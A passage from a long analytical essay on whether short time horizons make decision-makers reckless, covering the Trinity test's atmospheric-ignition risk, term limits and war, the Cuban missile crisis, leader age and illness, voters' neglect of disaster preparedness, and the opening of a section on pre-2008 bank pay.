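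Bethe was right about the physics. Ignition depended on whether energy losses exceeded gains, which is a fixed fact, so a million Trinity tests would all have had the same result. But people can be unsure about a fixed fact, just as they can be unsure whether they have added up a long column of figures correctly. Wiescher and Langanke say that, without measurements, the scientists could not have ruled ignition out before the test. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a future hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller had a motive for drawing this contrast, because he was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe. Bethe himself was a little less absolute soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate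 committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so if Compton did set this limit, a risk of three in a million was equivalent to 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War had killed several times that many people on a typical day. Someone who counted only living people, and who thought the bomb might shorten the war by even a day, could have defended a higher limit. But if the loss also includes everyone who would have been born later, three in a million may be far too high. Nothing in Buck's report suggests that Compton did this calculation, and he may have just wanted a number that sounded close to zero.

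### What Castle Bravo adds to a small probability

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of four to six megatons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, but it produced about 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A member of Congress said the explosion so far exceeded what anyone had expected that "you might say it was out of control".

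The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the heavier one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke it up and produced a great deal of extra fuel. The designers were some of the best weapons physicists in the world and had done their arithmetic correctly, but their model left out this reaction.

A calculated risk is therefore only part of the risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the general argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010): one also has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong, and for the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose that Compton's figure was correct if the argument was sound, that the argument had one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw, and that with such a flaw the chance of ignition was one in a hundred. The total risk is then

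0.999 × 0.000003 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000013,

or about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit. Most of that comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise version of the original calculation would hardly have helped. What would have helped is a second argument that did not share the first one's assumptions. Bethe had one by 1946. The stars contain the same elements as air and water, at temperatures around twenty times higher than a bomb produces outside itself, and they burn over millions or billions of years instead of exploding. He admitted that this relied on theory too, since nobody can put a thermometer into a star.

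Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the upper forecast. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 in LA-602, but it would not have mattered at the temperatures a real bomb can produce, where the margin was far larger. The yield of a new bomb depends on many engineering details, and early forecasts were often poor. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, expected the first bomb of the Trinity type to equal about 500 tons of TNT, and Trinity released roughly 20,000. The ignition question depended much less on such details, so Bravo is only weak evidence that Trinity was a close call, though it is a good reason to ask for a second argument.

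### Who could have stopped the test

The president had formal authority over the test. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, searched Groves's files to find out whether a president ever approved it. He found that on 30 December 1944 Franklin Roosevelt spent about half an hour with Groves and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and approved a progress report which mentioned that a full-scale test would "probably be desirable". Anders thinks they probably did not discuss the test. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, had a 45-minute briefing on the whole project that month. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

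Stimson, Groves and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, could also have halted the work, but in practice only the scientists knew enough to object. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no evidence they had ever asked civilian authorities to consider whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. At least one senior civilian, James Conant, had heard of the possibility anyway. Conant, a chemist who sat on the project's top policy group, watched the test a few minutes after hearing people joke about it. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

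Adolf Hitler seems to have been better informed about the danger than Presidents Roosevelt and Truman. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear explosion might continue without limit. Heisenberg gave no definite answer, and Speer discussed this with Hitler, who was not pleased. Germany gave up on a bomb, but for practical reasons.

Nobody asked Congress, the public or any other government about the risk to the atmosphere. Wartime secrecy would have made a public debate impossible, but a few physicists from outside the project could have reviewed the risk. In 1946, before the navy's first underwater test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science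 if it later learned how thin the published reasoning was. Bethe's public explanation appeared that same month.

### Deadlines, and whose lives were at stake

The timing of the test offers some support for the horizon explanation. The project had begun as a race against Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said that the scientists then came under pressure to work harder, not to stop, and that many of them could not explain well afterwards why they had carried on. The new deadline came from diplomacy. Truman was about to negotiate with Joseph Stalin at Potsdam, where the conference opened the day after the test, and American leaders wanted the result before the talks. AI developers now racing each other could likewise keep going after the rival that prompted them has dropped out.

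However, there is little sign that the deadline made anyone accept a greater risk of ignition. The scientists had been studying the question since 1942 and would have learned nothing new in a few more weeks. Only nitrogen measurements would have helped, and those were not available until the 1950s. The scientists had little to gain by waiting for them, because the calculation already assumed something close to the worst about nitrogen. They also believed that waiting would prolong a war in which thousands of people were dying every day. An independent review would have been an easier precaution, and they had had three years to arrange one.

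Short tenure explains even less, because ignition would have happened immediately, while those responsible were still in their posts. Old age doesn't explain much either. Stimson was 77, but Oppenheimer was 41, Bethe 39 and Teller 37, and ignition would have killed them all. Groves and his superiors stood to gain from showing that an enormously expensive project had worked, but none of them could have passed the loss from ignition on to others.

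However, having one's own life at stake is a weak safeguard against small risks. An American man of forty had roughly a 5 in 1,000 chance of dying in an ordinary year, so a three-in-a-million risk was about what he faced every five or six hours. Self-interest would have stopped a physicist from accepting a one-in-ten chance of burning the atmosphere, but it gave him almost no reason to care whether the risk was three in a million or thirty in a million, a difference of about 62,000 expected deaths among the people then alive. At that level, the scientists' caution had to come from concern for other people or from professional pride in getting the physics right.

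Radioactive fallout from the same test fits the explanation better, because it would mostly harm other people and much of the harm would take decades to appear. The planners understood fallout poorly and paid little attention to what it might do to local residents. About 65,000 people lived in the counties most at risk, and later studies estimated that the test probably caused several hundred cancers. Records published by the National Security Archive describe measurable radiation as far away as Trinidad, Colorado, 260 miles from the explosion.

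## Elections, last terms and old age: does a near end make leaders reckless?

The German leaders of 1917 and the people who ran the Trinity test had no fixed date for leaving their posts. Other leaders can foresee an end to their time in power. Many constitutions bar a president from standing again, every elected government faces another election, and an old or sick ruler knows that death may be near. If a short time horizon makes people reckless, such leaders should get into conflicts more often than others.

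### Last terms

In *Democratic peace and electoral accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) recorded which of 177 countries limited their leaders' terms between 1816 and 2001, and combined these records with data on conflicts between states. They studied pairs of countries because earlier research had found that democracies rarely fight each other, although they do fight autocracies.

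This peace between democracies depended on re-election. Two democracies whose leaders could both run again were less likely to fight than two autocracies, or than a democracy and an autocracy. If term limits barred at least one leader from running again, the two democracies were as likely to fight as those other pairs. In democracies that allow two terms, conflicts were also less likely in the leader's first term than in the second.

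The finding from comparing first and last terms is the more convincing of the two. Countries with term limits differ in many ways from countries without them. Most have presidential systems, for example, while prime ministers can usually serve for as long as they keep winning. Comparing terms under the same kind of limit removes much of that difference, but second-term leaders are still older and more experienced than first-term leaders, and because they have won re-election, they may be more popular or more skilful than average.

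The data also don't show which country started a conflict and which was its target. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) identifies who started each conflict, using data on 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. Leaders in their final term were over 50% more likely to start a conflict than leaders who could stand again. The researchers controlled for other differences they could observe, but they acknowledge that something unobserved might make a country more likely both to have a last-term leader and to start conflicts.

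Zeigler and colleagues also tested whether leaders start conflicts to distract voters from trouble at home, a motive close to gambling for resurrection. Recessions made leaders more likely to start a conflict, but only if they could stand for re-election. They cite an earlier study of the United States by Hess and Orphanides (1995), which put the chance of war at about 60% in years when the economy was in recession and the president could still seek re-election, against 30% in other years. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such results for the United States.

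Barring leaders from re-election seems to remove a restraint on starting conflicts in normal times and a temptation to start them in bad times. This partly agrees with Chiozza and Goemans's finding that leaders at high risk of losing office start fewer crises. Last-term leaders have to leave office anyway, so unlike leaders who hope to stay, they don't risk losing it through a war.

### Caring about the future without facing the voters

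*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) argues that last-term leaders start more conflicts because they cannot be re-elected, not because they stop caring about what happens after they leave. In its model, two countries can each stay at peace or attack. A surprise attack brings spoils, but the other country then fights back in every later term, and neither side gains anything from that war. Leaders bear only part of the losses from fighting, but they also value being in office, and voters are more likely to re-elect a leader who keeps the peace.

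Suppose each country's wealth is 100, a surprise attack wins 30, and fighting costs 20 a term. A leader who feels half the cost gains 30 − 10 = 20 from attacking this term and loses 10 in every term after that. If results one term away have the weight δ, those later losses add up to 10δ/(1 − δ), so the leader keeps the peace when

20 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least two-thirds. With four-year terms, this is a discount rate of no more than about 11% a year.

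Now suppose that each term in office is worth 10 to the leader, and that voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the peace and always remove one who attacks. If the leader can always stand again, attacking costs 20 in every later term instead of 10, so the leader keeps the peace at any discount rate up to about 19%. If the law allows only one more term, attacking costs 20 in that term and 10 in each term after it, and the highest discount rate at which the leader keeps the peace falls to about 14%.

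| Who decides | Gain from attacking this term | Loss in each later term | Highest yearly discount rate at which peace lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, who bear the full cost | 10 | 20 | 32% |
| Leader who can always stand again | 20 | 20 | 19% |
| First-term leader who can stand once more | 20 | 20 next term, then 10 | 14% |
| Last-term leader | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| Autocrat | 20 | 10 | 11% |

Under a two-term limit, a leader who discounts at 12% a year would therefore keep the peace in the first term and attack in the last, even though the discount rate stays the same. Leaders in this model go on caring about the country after they leave office, and the only thing that changes in the last term is that voters can no longer punish them.

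The autocrat in the last row is sure to stay in power permanently, yet is exactly as willing to attack as a leader who is sure to leave, because neither can gain or lose office by keeping the peace. If the model is right, a longer term would do little to make leaders careful unless voters or somebody else could still remove them for behaving badly.

Conconi and colleagues built the model to explain results they already had, so its fit with those results is not independent evidence. The model also assumes that voters punish leaders for using force, which is doubtful because even defeat did not visibly harm democratic leaders in Chiozza and Goemans's data. A last-term leader may also still need the legislature's votes or want their party to win the next election.

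### Kennedy and the midterm elections of 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Congressional elections were three weeks away. Kennedy was not on the ballot and could run again in 1964, but a bad result would have weakened him.

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled in the Harvard Gazette (2007) that most of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites in Cuba and then invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October 1962. The blockade had option value because he could still order an air strike later, but could not take one back. On 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey (15, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*) within a few months. The next day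 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. The public heard only that the United States had promised not to invade Cuba.

Sorensen wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The Harvard Gazette credits the same range to historians, probably repeating Kennedy's remark, and gives an estimate of 100 million deaths. These figures imply 33 to 50 million expected deaths. Kennedy's odds were only an impression he gave after the event. But even if they were ten times too high, the confrontation carried a risk of war more than 10,000 times the limit that Compton supposedly set for the atomic test, though a nuclear war would not have killed everyone.

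*Nuclear War* (2022), an opinion article, criticises accounts of the crisis for leaving out the elections. Some evidence suggests that they may have made Kennedy accept more risk. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the group on the first day that he saw the missiles mainly as a domestic political problem, not a military one. Kennedy also made the dispute public before trying to settle it with Khrushchev in private, which made it harder for either of them to back down.

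The elections may have mattered most before the crisis began. Cuba was an issue throughout the 1962 campaign, according to the Center for Politics, and on 4 September President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles there, in a statement Robert Kennedy helped draft. Six weeks later, the president could not ignore the missiles without breaking his word just before the vote. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the brothers agreed that the president would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing. That risk of removal would have existed even in a year without elections.

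More of the evidence is against an electoral motive. The historians Thomas Paterson and William Brophy searched the archives for signs of one and, in *October Missiles and November Elections* (1986), found little to suggest that the coming vote had determined Kennedy's decisions. Kennedy kept campaigning at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes him speaking in Illinois on 19 October while his advisers debated Cuba, but cancelling the trip would have alerted reporters. Once the crisis was public, he called off his remaining campaign trips and later his cabinet's. TIME's *Politics* reported at the time that people first assumed this would hurt the Democrats.

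Kennedy doesn't seem to have expected a lasting reward either. When an adviser told him the morning after the settlement that he looked ten feet tall, he replied, "That'll last a couple of weeks," according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Recalling the Cuban missile crisis* (2018). That was still long enough to cover the congressional elections, which were eight days away. The Democrats lost four seats in the House and gained three in the Senate, a result that *Bread-and-Butter Ballots* (Baker, 2002) calls "a wash".

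The secret promise about Turkey is harder to interpret. Kennedy had reason to hide it both from voters, who might have seen it as weakness, and from America's allies, who might have concluded that he would trade away their security. In 1987 his former secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the same exchange publicly if the private offer failed. Historians disagree about whether he would have used it. If so, he was willing to make an unpopular concession ten days before an election to avoid a war.

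On this evidence, the election gave Kennedy a reason to conceal a compromise, and may have pushed him into a promise in September that limited his choices. It is much harder to show that the election made him take a risk in October that he would have refused a year earlier. He also faced a deadline separate from the election, because the Soviets were getting the missiles ready to fire.

Kennedy could not know how large the risk was. The Harvard Gazette reports that the Soviets had nine tactical missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and that local commanders were authorized to fire them without asking Moscow. Historians dispute whether the commanders still had that authority at the height of the crisis, but an invasion would have been far more dangerous than the advisers who recommended it knew.

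### Older leaders

An old leader may have few years left to suffer the consequences of a war, regardless of term limits. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) studied more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, the older a country's leader was, the more likely the country was to start a militarised dispute and to escalate it. The pattern was strongest in regimes between democracy and autocracy, but it also appeared in democracies.

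The link between leaders' age and risk-taking reversed in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one ruler and not to a party or an army. This counts against the idea that a short remaining life makes leaders reckless. Personalist rulers face the fewest restraints, so if old age gave leaders a private reason to gamble, the effect should be clearest among them. However, the reversal may partly reflect survival. Rulers who took great risks when young often lost power or died, so those who grew old in office may always have been careful.

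In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023) studied close national elections between candidates who differed greatly in age. Contrary to the general pattern, countries were much less likely to get into military conflict when the older candidate narrowly won than when the younger one did.

Their method, regression discontinuity, addresses the fact that countries don't choose leaders at random, which can distort comparisons between old and young leaders. For example, voters who expect a war might prefer an experienced older candidate. Old leaders would then be in office during more wars without having caused them.

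A researcher can estimate the effect of electing an older leader by comparing close elections between, say, a 70-year-old and a 45-year-old. Voters who elect the older candidate by 20 points probably want something different from voters who elect the younger one by 20 points. But rain on polling day might change a result decided by half a point, so countries that narrowly elect the older candidate should otherwise be similar to countries that narrowly elect the younger one. The researcher plots later conflict against the older candidate's margin of victory, fits one line to the elections that candidate lost and another to those the candidate won, and takes the gap between the lines at a margin of zero as the estimated effect.

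The method needs many close elections, and there are never very many for national leaders. With so few, chance can produce a large gap in outcomes. The blog post *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) discusses a published finding that American governors who narrowly won their elections lived five to ten years longer than candidates who narrowly lost. The gap was statistically significant, but the post rejects the finding, partly because common sense makes such a large effect very unlikely. An effect of a leader's age on war is easier to believe, but its size could be just as uncertain.

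Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that age was the cause. Bertoli and Hazlett (2025) explain in *Seeing Like a District* that a close election makes the countries comparable, but not the candidates. The older candidate may also have more experience or belong to a different party. A 45-year-old who almost beats a 70-year-old probably has some unusual strength that made up for having had less time to become known. The method therefore measures the effect of electing the older candidate, including any other differences between the candidates, rather than the effect of age alone. Bertoli and Hazlett found that 17 of 28 studies using such designs, published in three leading political science journals since 2020, were inconsistent about which kind of effect they had measured.

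Some of the apparent caution of older winners could come from keeping the same party in power rather than from age, since the older candidate in a close race may often belong to the governing party. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) used the same method and found that leaders from challenger parties start more disputes, especially in their first year.

The two age studies also cover different leaders. Horowitz and colleagues included dictators and leaders who won easily, while Bertoli and colleagues studied close elections in democracies, though they report that their sample is fairly representative of democracies in general. The close elections are more useful to a voter choosing between an old candidate and a young one. The pattern across the wider group of leaders can still help predict which governments will be in disputes next year, even if age doesn't cause it.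 Neither study isolates the effect of having few years left to live, because older leaders also have longer careers behind them and often a more secure hold on office. Chiozza and Goemans linked that security to starting more crises.

### Sick leaders

Illness comes closer than old age to isolating the effect of a short remaining life, because leaders can fall seriously ill at fifty as well as at eighty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) collected data on leaders' health to study how approaching death affects a leader's hold on power. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* treats the onset of a chronic, life-threatening illness as random.

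In their theory, a ruler's backers stay loyal because they expect rewards later. Suppose an autocrat needs 50 backers out of 1,000 people who might serve. A backer who helps a rival take power has a 5% chance of keeping his place, because the rival can choose any 50 of the 1,000. If a healthy, established ruler is sure to keep him, staying loyal raises his chance by 95 percentage points. If the ruler has only an even chance of surviving, a loyal backer's chance of keeping his place falls to 52.5% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), and the advantage of loyalty is half as large. The same happens in a democracy, but it matters less because most of what a government provides goes to everybody, including people who backed the loser.

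There is evidence that backers and rivals were more likely to overthrow a leader who was going to die soon, particularly in autocracies. Leaders near death therefore face a greater risk of losing power before they die, which is one reason rulers hide their illnesses.

Economic growth was higher under sick leaders, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret as the leaders' effort to stay in power for the time they had left. This counts against the idea that dying leaders simply take what they can and stop caring how their country does. But a leader can raise growth now by reducing it later, for example by borrowing, so the finding doesn't show whether a dying leader would accept a risk of disaster in twenty years.

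A ruler's old age can also affect other people's willingness to take risks. Magni Berton and Panel, in *Elderhood and compliance*, studied 149 countries from 1946 to 2001 and found that civil war was less likely in a dictatorship when the dictator was older. They found no such effect in democracies. Because rebellion is dangerous, opponents outside the regime may do better to wait for an old dictator to die, but his own backers may lose their positions if they wait.

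### From small disputes to catastrophe

Most of this research measures militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. A count of disputes can give the seizure of a fishing boat the same weight as the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers have recorded more than 2,000 disputes since 1816. Many caused no deaths, and only about a hundred became wars, usually defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

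A 50% increase in the chance of starting a dispute therefore doesn't imply a 50% increase in the chance of starting a nuclear war. A last-term president might be quicker to send a warship to a disputed island, knowing he can call it back, but be just as frightened of nuclear war as a president who can stand again. In the numerical example, if an attack were certain to cost the country all of its wealth of 100, a leader who felt half the cost would lose 50 to win 30, and would not attack even in a last term. But a 1% chance of the same ruin would add only half a point to the cost the leader feels, so it would hardly change the decision. The studies of last terms and age don't measure how leaders respond to such small risks of ruin.

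They also don't cover projects that could benefit an old leader personally if completed sooner. Some people hope advanced AI will do this by speeding up medicine. Winning a border dispute doesn't extend a leader's life, so a leader's age could matter much more for AI than it does for war.

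## Disaster preparedness in the United States: what voters reward

Elections seem to restrain leaders from starting wars, but they can only restrain or reward what voters notice. Natural disasters are a good test of what voters notice because governments can spend money before or after them. Preparedness spending, such as on levees and firefighter training, reduces the damage from future disasters. Relief spending, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, comes afterwards. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year in the United States. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

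If voters reward relief and ignore preparedness, a president who wants to be re-elected has little reason to spend money before a flood. Even a president who cares a great deal about the next twenty years might therefore neglect preparedness.

### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief and preparedness and added up what each county received in the three years before an election. They then compared each county with itself over time, after removing national swings, to test whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose more than it did elsewhere.

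When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, that is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them, which could make relief seem to win more votes than it did. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the incumbent party's previous vote share. That does not fully solve the problem, since a government might also favour places where its support is growing for other reasons.

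Most of the paper's tests point to something other than short memories, despite the "myopic" in its title. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit can't be the main reason they didn't reward preparedness. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared needs, so it is hard to tell whether voters dislike paying in advance or just reward money paid to individuals.

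### How $1 of preparedness saves $15

Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% more is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided in one cycle for each extra dollar spent.

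A levee keeps working after one four-year cycle, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its effect each year, a rate borrowed from studies of factory equipment, and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over four years, these two rates together divide the value of the savings by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. The savings are therefore worth $7.37/1.47 in the first cycle, $7.37/1.47² in the second, and so on, for a total of about $15.

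The largest assumption is that the spending caused the fall in damage. Counties often get preparedness money after a bad disaster, and damage usually falls after an unusually bad period anyway. Healy and Malhotra therefore controlled for earlier damage, but a county that wins a flood grant may also be improving its building rules or drains.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $3 to about $27 saved per dollar spent, though even $3 would be a good return. The $15 figure is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, so if the government funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. But the figure counts only damage to property and crops, not any lives saved.

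Short tenure alone does not explain why a president would turn down such a return. On these figures, a president who cared only about damage in the next four-year term would still count about $5 of savings for each dollar spent. If the president had only an even chance of being in office to see those savings, they would count for $2.50. But the savings go to residents, who don't seem to reward the president with votes.

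### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that voters could produce this pattern without being short-sighted. In their model, politicians know more than voters about whether prevention is needed, and some politicians profit from prevention spending, for instance through favours to the firms that get the contracts.

Suppose one town in five needs a flood wall, and only each town's mayor knows whether it does. Of 100 mayors, 30 are corrupt and would build a wall anywhere for the kickbacks. The 70 honest mayors would build only where a wall is needed, so 14 of them would build. Voters who see a wall going up should therefore think there is a 68% chance (30 out of 44) that their mayor is corrupt. An untried challenger has only a 30% chance of being corrupt, so voters would do better to vote the mayor out.

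Honest mayors won't build a flood wall, even in towns that need one, if they expect voters to suspect them of corruption and punish them for it. Corrupt mayors will hold back too if they value the job more than the kickback. Because nobody builds, voters learn nothing bad about their mayors and have no reason to replace them, even though they know some towns are going without walls they need. Disaster relief doesn't raise the same suspicion, because everyone can see the flooded houses.

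A laboratory experiment supports part of this argument, though its sample of thirty students was very small. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes how the political scientist Talbot Andrews and her colleagues gave the students real money and had them prevent simulated disasters. "Leaders" knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it to "citizens". When leaders could keep the excess, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

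Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, found something similar in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He asked people to choose between imaginary candidates with different disaster policies. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when he told them how well the policies had turned out, they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. Respondents seemed to expect preparedness to fail, but Hartmann found no sign that this was because they thought politicians were corrupt.

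The remedy depends on why voters don't reward preparedness. If they care too little about the future, a government has to act against their wishes or change what they want. If they doubt that spending on preparedness will do any good, it may be enough for someone they trust to confirm that the danger is real and check how the government spends the money.

### Do voters want preparedness after all?

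Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans to test whether living through a disaster makes people more willing to prepare for the next one. They asked each person how they would divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and whether they would vote for a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage.

People who had been through disasters allocated no more to preparedness than people who hadn't. Bechtel and Mannino found this using both people's own accounts and records of damage and injuries in their counties. Patience made a small difference. The most patient people allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, and were somewhat more willing to support the dam. This is direct evidence that voters' own time horizons matter, though $2 million out of $100 million can't explain much of the gap in federal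 spending.

Information had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of the people that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave about $5 million more to preparedness than the group told nothing, which gave about $44 million on average. Telling another third about relief made no difference. The small effect of such a dramatic claim about preparation is a little surprising, but many people already wanted to spend nearly half the money on preparedness. In the dam question, people supported the dam less when it cost more.

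When dividing $100 million between disaster relief and preparedness, the median person gave preparedness 48%. Bechtel and Mannino report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, a ratio that would leave about $3 million of the $100 million for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino were trying to explain why voters oppose preparedness spending, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the 48% result as evidence that voters support it.

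In national surveys by Gilens and colleagues, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Most also preferred prevention to relief and said they would reward candidates more for it. Respondents could have said this just to sound responsible, so the researchers also looked at actual votes. They found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. This is useful evidence, though officials may put such measures on the ballot only when they expect them to pass.

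According to Gilens and colleagues, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told people what their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, and on average people wanted about six times as much spent on each. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, and gave more weight to constituents' support for relief than to their support for prevention. A legislator who makes these mistakes will neglect preparedness even if voters would welcome it, and will have little reason to publicize any preparedness work that gets done.

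These surveys don't contradict Healy and Malhotra, who measured votes rather than what people wanted. Voters may value preparedness and still fail to reward it because they never hear about it. Survey respondents learn what each candidate has done, but a levee that holds rarely makes the news. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish prevention spending, provided that it isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and is well explained. These conditions are hard to meet. In Gailmard and Patty's model, for example, voters withhold support because they can't tell whether the spending is wasteful.

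### Programmes that a later president can cancel

Voters' concern about flooding can also fade before the government finishes building protection against it. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger effort to protect the city from floods. The planned completion date moved from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, although the two polls asked slightly different questions.

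In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried to make preparedness more visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote by nearly two points more in these communities' counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed from others in other ways. President George W. Bush cancelled the programme in February 2001, the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme reportedly helped limit the damage.

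Something similar happened to its larger successor, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC). Congress provided for the programme in a 2018 law that President Donald Trump signed. In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, FEMA announced it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective", and cancelling applications from the previous few years. Members of Congress from both parties asked FEMA to restore it, and twenty states sued. In August a federal judge in Massachusetts barred FEMA from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and in December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful.

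Most of the savings from BRIC would have come after the president left office, whether he was in his first term or his last, so being in his last term doesn't by itself explain the decision to end it. FEMA's stated reason was waste, a charge that is hard to answer when the benefit is avoided flood damage. The case shows that a leader who pays for prevention can't count on a successor to finish it, which makes the investment less attractive from the start.

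### Disasters that have never happened

Flood preparedness is relatively easy to evaluate because floods recur. Healy and Malhotra could estimate how much preparedness saved because, in 95% of their observations, the county had suffered at least one damaging event in the previous three years. Voters can also learn from repeated disasters. In Hartmann's experiment, people who kept seeing preparedness work became more willing to reward it. Nobody can collect this kind of evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an engineered virus killing most people.

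Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year and a government halves it. The chance of getting through a four-year term safely rises from about 96% to 98%. Voters will almost certainly see nothing happen either way, so they can't tell a government that halved the risk from one that wasted the money. Gailmard and Patty's problem also gets worse, because voters can't use past disasters to judge whether the danger is real.

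Democracies often prepare properly for a disaster only after one has happened. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, and Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control in their state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government spent heavily, perhaps too heavily, on airport security. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no voters to learn from it or to punish the leaders who had failed to prevent it.

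Leaders would therefore need support for prevention before any disaster had shown the need for it. Israel, Hungary and Wales have appointed officials to speak for future generations, partly because ordinary politics gives leaders little reason to act early. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, since people often brought up prevention without prompting. But the surveys covered storms, fires, floods and epidemics, which Americans have seen many times, so they can't show whether voters would pay to prevent a kind of disaster that nobody has seen.

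## Bankers before 2008: keeping the gains and passing on the losses

Just as voters rarely notice a disaster that a government has prevented, a bank's owners can't easily tell whether this year's profit came from good lending or from loans that will fail in five years. Before the financial crisis of 2008, large banks paid their managers a yearly bonus based mainly on that year's results, and the managers kept it whatever happened later. A bank failure is a much smaller disaster than a nuclear war, but banks fail often enough, and publish enough about pay, for researchers to study how bankers behave when they have more or less to lose.

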